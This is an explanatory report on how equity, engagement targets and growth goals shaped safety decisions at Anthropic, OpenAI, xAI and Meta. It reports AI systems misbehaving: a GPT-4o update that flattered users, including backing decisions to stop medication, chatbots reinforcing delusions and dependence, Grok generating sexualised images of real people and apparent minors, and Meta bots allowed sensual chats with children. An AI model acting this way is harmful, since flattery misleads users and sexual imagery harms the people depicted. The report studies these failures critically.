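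Anthropic's prospectus openly warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its product, as CBS News noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also admits it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. But after a close reading, Zvi thought the document still played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

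Anthropic's voting rules limit the power of outside investors. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. An investor who wanted faster launches could complain or sell, but would struggle to replace the management. The rules do less to counter the founders' own financial interest, which their shares make much the same as the investors'. Employees also get special votes on certain matters, and Zvi reports that these depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity, which loosens the link between wealth and power.

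### A worked example

Shares can distort a decision even when their owner judges the risk correctly. Suppose an AI company worth $25 billion is deciding whether to launch a new model. If the launch goes well, the company's value rises by 20%, or $5 billion. If it goes badly, the model causes $1 trillion of harm and the company collapses. An employee with $5 million in shares gains $1 million in the first case and loses all $5 million in the second.

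Let p be the chance of disaster. For the employee, the launch breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − p) × $1 million = p × $5 million

The solution is p = 1/6, or about 17%. For society, counting only the company's gain and the harm, the equation is:

(1 − p) × $5 billion = p × $1,000 billion

This gives p = 1/201, or about 0.5%. At any risk between 0.5% and 17%, the launch is good for the employee's finances and bad for the world. The table shows the average result for each.

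| Chance of disaster | Employee | Society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$0.99 million | +$4.0 billion |
| 1% | +$0.94 million | −$5.1 billion |
| 10% | +$0.40 million | −$95.5 billion |
| 20% | −$0.20 million | −$196 billion |

The gap exists because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. The company's owners bear at most $25 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, and other people bear the rest. A larger holding makes the money harder to ignore, but the employee's break-even point is the same with $50,000 in shares as with $50 million, because gains and losses both change in proportion to the holding.

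Being able to sell shares makes the problem worse if the harm takes time to appear. Suppose the launch goes well at first, the employee's shares rise to $6 million, and the employee sells half of them. If a disaster then makes the remaining shares worthless, the employee still has $3 million. The overall loss is only $2 million, so the break-even risk doubles to 33%.

The employee also has to estimate p, and nobody knows the true figure. An honest engineer who would refuse to launch at a 5% risk might be a little too quick to accept an argument that the real risk is 0.3% when $1 million depends on the launch. Most of the harm from shares may happen this way, because the engineer would never feel any conflict between money and conscience.

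### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is that the employee might be among the victims. The employee would stop at the same 0.5% risk as society only if the disaster seemed as bad to them as losing $200 million. Someone who expects it to kill their family would probably consider it much worse than that and be cautious without outside pressure, but someone who expects a cyberattack on hospitals in another country might not consider it as bad. Personal fear is therefore a better safeguard against extinction than against disasters that mostly affect strangers.

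Most people also dislike gambling with their savings. An employee whose entire wealth is $5 million in shares may fear losing it far more than they would enjoy another $1 million, so they may refuse a risk well below 17%. Options can have the opposite effect, because a recent hire whose options let them buy shares later at today's price gains from any rise but has little to lose from a fall.

Society's side of the calculation is too simple as well. A useful model benefits its users by more than they pay for it. If the total benefit were $50 billion instead of $5 billion, society could accept a risk of nearly 5%. The company's size matters too. At Anthropic's closing value of $1.27 trillion, a 20% rise is worth $254 billion. If we count the loss of the company itself as well as $1 trillion of harm to others, the launch would break even for society at a risk of about 10%, which is not far from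 the employee's 17%. For a disaster costing $100 trillion, the gap would be very large again. The problem arises when the harm is much larger than the company's value, so a trillion-dollar company has more reason than a small one to avoid moderately large disasters.

A single employee rarely decides a launch, so an engineer can do little alone to raise the share price, and one who objects may not change the outcome. But objecting can cost the engineer a lot of money. If the $5 million in shares had not yet vested, and speaking up carried a 10% chance of dismissal, the expected loss would be $500,000 whatever happened to the launch. Shares may therefore influence ordinary staff less through hope of a higher price than through fear of losing what the company has promised them. At OpenAI, exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk.

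### The letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been open with it. Microsoft then announced that it would hire him. Over 700 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within a week, Altman was back and most of the board had left. A sale of staff shares was pending, so many of those who signed stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

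It is hard to say how much the employees' shares influenced their judgement, even though the letter looks like strong evidence that they did. The employees had other reasons to sign. The board had explained little, and a law firm that later investigated found its reasons for dismissing Altman lacking. Some staff presumably liked Altman, wanted to save their work, or didn't want to be the only person on their team who hadn't signed. In *Who should control AI?*, Griffin (2025) treats the letter as a case of employees holding a company to account, and argues that employees should control the boards of AI companies.

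Because nearly everyone signed the letter, it is hard to test the role of money by checking whether people with more shares to sell were more likely to sign. The threat to leave for Microsoft is also ambiguous, since carrying it out would have ruined the value of OpenAI's shares, while making it could have protected that value. The letter does show that shares and loyalty can lead employees to the same choice. When they do, a board that wants to slow a company down may have almost no staff on its side.

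### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, two months before Coxon's shares in the company were due to vest. Anthropic went public the month they would have vested. Coxon might have made a very large sum by waiting those two months, so the decision to leave is good evidence that the concern was sincere.

Coxon considered it reckless to continue developing advanced AI, but did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. An employee could therefore consider a company careful by industry standards and still conclude that no amount of care made the work acceptable.

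The case shows that unvested shares don't always keep worried people in their jobs. It is weaker evidence of how shares usually affect such decisions. Coxon still had a financial interest in AI after leaving Anthropic, through shares in OpenAI, and those shares may have made leaving easier to afford. People with the same worries who decide to wait two months don't appear in the news. If waiting is common, resignations and public criticism should cluster just after vesting dates and share sales, which the companies could check in their records.

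### When shares encourage caution

Shares arguably make staff more careful. A bonus for launching pays out before anyone knows whether the launch was wise, whereas shares lose value if the product later causes a scandal. Anthropic says in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and finances. Employees who own its shares therefore have a reason to prevent accidents that would frighten customers, much like the restaurant owner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's work who protects the long-term value of the business.

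Owning shares gives staff the strongest reason to avoid harm when they can't sell quickly. Anthropic allowed eligible employees to sell up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after it publishes its results for 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Companies usually impose such limits to keep the share price steady, but the limits also lengthen the time in which bad news can reduce the value of employees' shares. This incentive is weak for harms that take years to appear or that customers never notice, and it doesn't reflect any damage beyond the company's value.

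Wealth can also make people independent. An engineer who has sold $30 million of shares can risk annoying a manager, or resign, without worrying about money. Frequent share sales therefore weaken one of the main pressures to keep quiet, though they also make it easier for the most cautious employees to leave.

Anthropic appears to worry about who its shares attract. Fore cites Axios reports that Amodei is concerned about keeping employees who are committed to the mission, and that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy".

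The question at least tells new staff that the company might one day ask this of them. It is a weak test of character, because the right answer is easy to give and the rewards for getting the job are huge. By November 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, and some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. A candidate may also answer sincerely and feel differently after watching the shares rise for three years.

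Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most of its current staff joined when the shares were already valuable. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Rapid growth alone could weaken a culture, even if nobody joined for the money.

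Shares can't fully explain risky decisions. Altman had no equity in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000, according to Fortune (2026). By the arithmetic in the worked example, he should have been the least biased person in the company. Yet OpenAI under Altman has pursued growth as hard as any of its rivals, which suggests that removing a leader's shares would leave much of the pressure in place.

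## How did targets for user approval and growth shape ChatGPT?

Altman had no shares in OpenAI, but the company measured success in other ways, including by how many people used ChatGPT. In early 2023, a few months after the chatbot's release, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used it. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). Researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and didn't see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

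The article first appeared in The New York Times and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained right away that it praised almost anything, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model said the idea had potential. Sycophancy could also be dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected reports of the model endorsing users' decisions to stop taking their medication.

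The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

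A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose training gives a weight of w to users' approval and 1 − w to the older signal. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their total scores are:

honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer beats the honest one once w is above one third. Suppose two engineers each make a change that adds 0.2 to w, starting from zero. If they test their changes separately, the honest answer wins 0.74 to 0.66 each time. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company has to test changes together as well as separately.

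OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the combined model and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, the clear favourite was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on the standard question sets, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

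OpenAI also had a Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and tested new versions by talking to them. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI's post-mortem describes a vaguer warning. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Overriding a vague unease is easier to excuse than overriding a specific warning that turned out to be right. In either version, though, the people whose job was to notice this kind of problem had noticed that something was off.

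OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". It is still unclear who made it. Turley oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't name anyone as having overruled the team, and the post-mortem says only that "we" decided. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed who authorised the release as an open question.

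On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

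OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These are serious changes to launch review, but they don't cover staff targets or rewards. Georgetown Law noted in July that the company had not arranged for outside verification of the fixes.

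### Training on approval, then choosing by approval

OpenAI used people's reactions to ChatGPT both to train the model and to judge the work of the staff who trained it. Each use can cause problems on its own.

Training on user approval rewards whatever people like, including flattery. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?", Lee 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologise or make peace. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. If these people had clicked a thumbs-up, training on that feedback would have treated the conversation as a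 success.

OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before April 2025. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Schechner et al., 2025), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on users' choices. People who worked on early versions said that this barely improved the model's results in science or reasoning, but that the model did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

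Internal dashboards also showed staff how GPT-4o was affecting the number of daily users, and the company promoted the figures on Slack and at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". Neither newspaper reported that anyone's bonus depended on it, so the evidence points to status as the reward. An engineer who wanted to give user feedback less weight would have been arguing against one of the most admired results in the company. In the terms of the two-task model, staff had a visible measure of use but no such measure for the work of looking for flattery.

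GPT-4o learned in training to produce answers that users liked, and OpenAI then used A/B tests to measure whether users liked them. An A/B test can catch a training mistake only if it measures something that training didn't already reward. Choosing a winner from several versions made this worse, since the version people liked best was likely to be one of the more flattering ones. ChatGPT use then rose, which seemed to confirm that the training method worked. According to Schechner and colleagues, GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on the same signals for later updates, despite the earlier warnings.

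The expert testers did not depend on any of these numbers, which made their opinion especially valuable but also easy to outvote.

OpenAI's own explanation gives less weight to incentives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main lesson was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, which some staff were already developing. Missing tests are a common engineering failure, and engineers can overlook them without having any incentive to do so. But a company's priorities also affect which tests it has not yet built. The April case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have held HH back if the model had failed a sycophancy test but users still loved it, because no such test was in place.

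### Code Orange

HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harm people have linked to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and some experts say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

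Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied ChatGPT's emotional effects, partly by following 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it does make a rise in use poor evidence that users are doing well.

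In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Many users found it cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and complained that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange in the spring, to get more people working on sycophancy.

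A team could reach a 5% target by making ChatGPT's answers faster or more accurate, without making them more flattering. But engineers who had just made ChatGPT safer now heard that the result was a commercial problem, and flattery had already worked. That autumn, OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI also planned to allow sexual conversations for adults, and that a safety executive opposed the plan before OpenAI dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, which she denies.

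OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a sensible measure for most products, but OpenAI needs another one to tell usefulness from flattery, because people in the *Science* experiment also wanted to return to the AI that flattered them.

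Altman went further in his "code red" memo in December, telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and saying it should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, according to Schechner and colleagues. He thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training. The company said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. If that is right, OpenAI kept a useful signal and limited its weight, which is good engineering. The memo still shows that the company returned to the same source of growth within eight months of the rollback.

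### Did OpenAI accept lower use for a safer model?

After April, OpenAI also did things that a company interested only in growth would probably have avoided. It published a detailed account of its mistake within a week of the rollback. Later it estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users "revolting", partly because they found the newer model cold.

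Retiring GPT-4o probably had little effect on how much people used ChatGPT. According to a notice from OpenAI (2026), 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates its popularity, since most people had lost access to it the previous summer, but it means that few people had to switch. The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a bigger risk, because it changed the default for everyone. OpenAI has not published how much use it lost as a result. ChatGPT missed a target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), but strong competition from Google could explain that too. By October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 500 million at the time of the rollback.

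OpenAI was therefore willing to risk losing some usage to make its model safer, though lawsuits and bad publicity also gave it commercial reasons to do so at the time. It hasn't had to accept a large and lasting loss of usage, so whether it would is unknown.

### Flattery and emotional reliance in 2026

Newer models flatter people less. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Outside researchers have also found improvements, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, among others, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy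 dependence.

The problem hasn't gone away. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt that told the model to put accuracy first. It also counted the opposite failure, in which a model was too cold.

| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Too cold, ordinary prompt | Too cold, accuracy prompt |
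|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

A short instruction removed most of the flattery, so companies can reduce much of what remains. But the instruction also made the models colder, which is what users disliked about GPT-5. A company that tracks daily use will soon notice if coldness drives people away, but its figures may never show the harm flattery does. The percentages come from test scenarios and don't measure how often ChatGPT flatters people in ordinary use.

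There is less evidence about emotional reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of whether its models encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for these tests and warns against using the results to estimate how common the problem is, so they can show that a model is improving but not whether fewer people depend on it.

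### Advertising and Zoë Hitzig's resignation

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who use the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024, according to Tech Report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began.

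In January, OpenAI made several promises about ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, users could turn off personalisation, and OpenAI would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The launch terms in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". OpenAI chooses ads by matching them to the user's conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads.

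Hitzig (2026) explained why she left in *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She accepts that advertising can pay for free access and doesn't think it is wrong in itself. But people have told ChatGPT private things about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she argues that advertising gives OpenAI a reason to use what they reveal and to keep them talking. OpenAI set its own limits on advertising and can change them. Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned those promises as its advertising business rewarded engagement. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules but feared that later ones would not.

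The claim about incentives is plausible. A Go subscriber who sends twice as many messages costs OpenAI more in computing but still pays $8 a month. When ads appear below the answers, the extra messages can also bring in revenue. Since May 2026, advertisers have also been able to pay by the click, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*. OpenAI replies that people will stop using a chatbot they don't trust. Samantha Jacobson, an advertising executive at the company, said it would protect trust even at the expense of revenue (Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for* the good of humanity).

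Hitzig offers the reported pursuit of daily users as evidence that OpenAI's principles may already be eroding, but that evidence fits only part of her argument. OpenAI released HH more than nine months before it showed any ads, so competition for users was enough to produce a flattering chatbot. The promise not to optimise for time spent also allows a target like the one in the Code Orange memo, because a person can open ChatGPT every day and use it for only two minutes.

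OpenAI has since loosened some of its limits on ads. In April 2026, it stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). In August, its rules still banned ads for legal services. By 20 November, OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allowed licensed professionals to advertise legal services in the United States, and approved health and finance companies to advertise there case by case. The rules still ban ads for political campaigning, and any ads in conversations about sensitive health conditions, grief, loneliness or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

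These changes fit Hitzig's prediction of gradual loosening, but they are weaker evidence than a broken promise would be. OpenAI had said at launch that it would expand as its safeguards matured, and an ad for dental care next to a question about toothpaste doesn't exploit anyone. Search Engine Journal reported that ads appeared on 28.69% of commercial health prompts in one company's survey, but explained that this didn't show a breach because the survey covered shopping queries, not personal health conversations.

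The more important promises seem to have held so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate systems for choosing ads and writing answers. Advertisers still don't see conversations. Since 30 October, however, OpenAI has been able to reword an ad to suit the conversation without the advertiser approving each version, unless the advertiser opts out (Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*).

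OpenAI is under growing financial pressure. By late October, it was showing ads in 89 countries. Its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and Digiday puts OpenAI's target at $2.5 billion. Bloomberg reports that the company as a whole missed several monthly sales targets in 2026. Hitzig wanted a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations for advertising. OpenAI currently makes those decisions itself, and outsiders can read its policies but not the targets it gives its advertising team.

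## What happened at xAI and Meta when growth goals met staff warnings?

Safety staff at Meta and at X, the social network owned by xAI, warned managers about sexual content, and both companies went ahead anyway. Their warnings were much more specific than the concerns of OpenAI's testers, who had only a vague sense that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update. The warnings at Meta and X concerned risky product features rather than dangerous capabilities. Most of what the public knows about xAI's decisions comes from former employees who spoke to reporters, while a lawsuit has made many of Meta's internal messages public.

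### The push to make Grok popular

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with companies that had started years earlier. Its chatbot, Grok, used to rank dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's list of free apps. The fullest account of xAI's response is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

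In spring 2025, Musk left his US government post and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. Two people said that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new engagement metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

A company that measures time spent has reason to favour different products from one that counts daily users. Suppose one person asks Grok a factual question and leaves after 20 seconds, while another chats with a virtual girlfriend for half an hour. Each counts as one daily user, but if xAI added up the seconds, the second person would count for 90 times as much as the first. A team that made Grok answer questions faster might then lower its own score.

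A few weeks before Musk's return, xAI asked the staff who help shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver stating that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The waiver alone doesn't prove that xAI planned to make sexual products, because people who filter such material have to look at it too.

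Three people said xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual content when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two people said this rule had changed by summer 2025. One employee said a team working on audio regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) reports that Business Insider separately interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom described seeing large amounts of explicit material, including users' requests for child abuse images.

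Within weeks of Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained and verified instructions from the Grok website's code for Ani to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". These instructions are the best documentary evidence that xAI wanted to hold people's attention, because somebody wrote that aim into the product. Some engineers left after xAI assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects, according to a press investigation summarised by Herald Business.

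### Warnings from X's safety staff

Two sources told the Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that xAI's tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The messages are not public. The concern had a clear technical basis, because X caught child abuse material mainly by comparing images with a database of known ones, and a newly generated image would not match anything in it.

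Signs of trouble appeared well before the scandal. A worker on the image generator said that requests to "undress" someone were common from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Yet X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

Two people told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business reports that the team had about six members in late 2025 and later shrank. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods. The team's main job was to prevent severe harm, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger team might not have stopped the sexual images. A few senior leaders were responsible for preventing other widespread harms. Three of them announced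 in early December that they were leaving, the same month that xAI built image editing into X for anyone with an account.

### The images and xAI's response

Users could now reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to remove the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. xAI's own policy banned sexual content involving children and pornography using real people's likenesses, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Grok sexual images draw rebuke, France flags content as illegal* (2026). xAI had therefore released a tool that did not reliably follow the company's policy.

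The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is about 11,000 images an hour in total. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated 6,700 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The exact number is uncertain, but both estimates are in the thousands per hour. Some later accounts overstate the figure for children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats it as a minimum number of child abuse images, but it was an estimate of sexualised images in which the subjects looked like children.

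xAI first limited image generation to paying users, which critics said turned the abuse into a source of income. X then blocked everyone from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, and said it would stop users from creating such images wherever they were illegal. The Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the separate Grok app. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" and blamed hacking of prompts for unexpected results. Even if he was right about nudity, many of the complaints concerned people whom Grok had put in underwear or tiny bikinis.

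Meanwhile, Musk was celebrating Grok's growth. Average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower. The images may have caused only part of the increase, since Musk was also promoting a new model and the scandal brought publicity.

### What regulators and courts have done about Grok

In March 2026, an Amsterdam court banned xAI from making or distributing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. Liberal.gr's *Ολλανδία* ("The Netherlands") reports that xAI argued it could not guarantee it would prevent abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. The court found that users could get around the safeguards. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day for violations, up to €10 million for each company, according to Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok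 «раздевать» людей без их согласия* ("Dutch court bans Grok from 'undressing' people without their consent").

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not reached even a provisional finding on whether X broke the law. The maximum fine is 10% of global revenue. The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, partly into whether X carried out the required risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*. The Commission had not issued a decision by early December, when a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Its €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches.

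Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia claims that xAI removed standard safeguards to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). It also cites published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent". The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 proven violations would cost $25 million. Both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what happened inside xAI.

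xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. In July, it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Users who make such images are certainly responsible for doing so, but that doesn't settle whether xAI should have given them the tool after its sister company's staff had warned about this use.

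### How Meta came to allow "sensual" chats with children

At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants found Meta's chatbot much harder to provoke than its rivals, but it was also more boring. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that product managers then told staff Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the chatbot's limits and allowed explicit content in romantic role-play. According to people familiar with the episode, staff warned that adults could talk to sexualised underage characters and that children could have sexual conversations with bots.

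Some of the warnings from the following months are public because New Mexico's attorney general obtained them for a lawsuit. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think a product creating underage romantic characters for adults was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

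According to court papers, an employee reported in February 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. But according to a meeting summary from the same month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

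Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited. They record what colleagues said he wanted, and managers may invoke the boss's name to win an argument. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and points to the limits he supported. The documents fit both accounts if he wanted some limits but fewer than his safety staff did.

In August 2025, Reuters revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, found that the rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

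Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them errors that conflicted with its policies. A rule with a cut-off at age 13 looks more like a deliberate compromise than a mistake, though the people who approved such a long document may not have read every example. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that, according to current and former employees, the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement.

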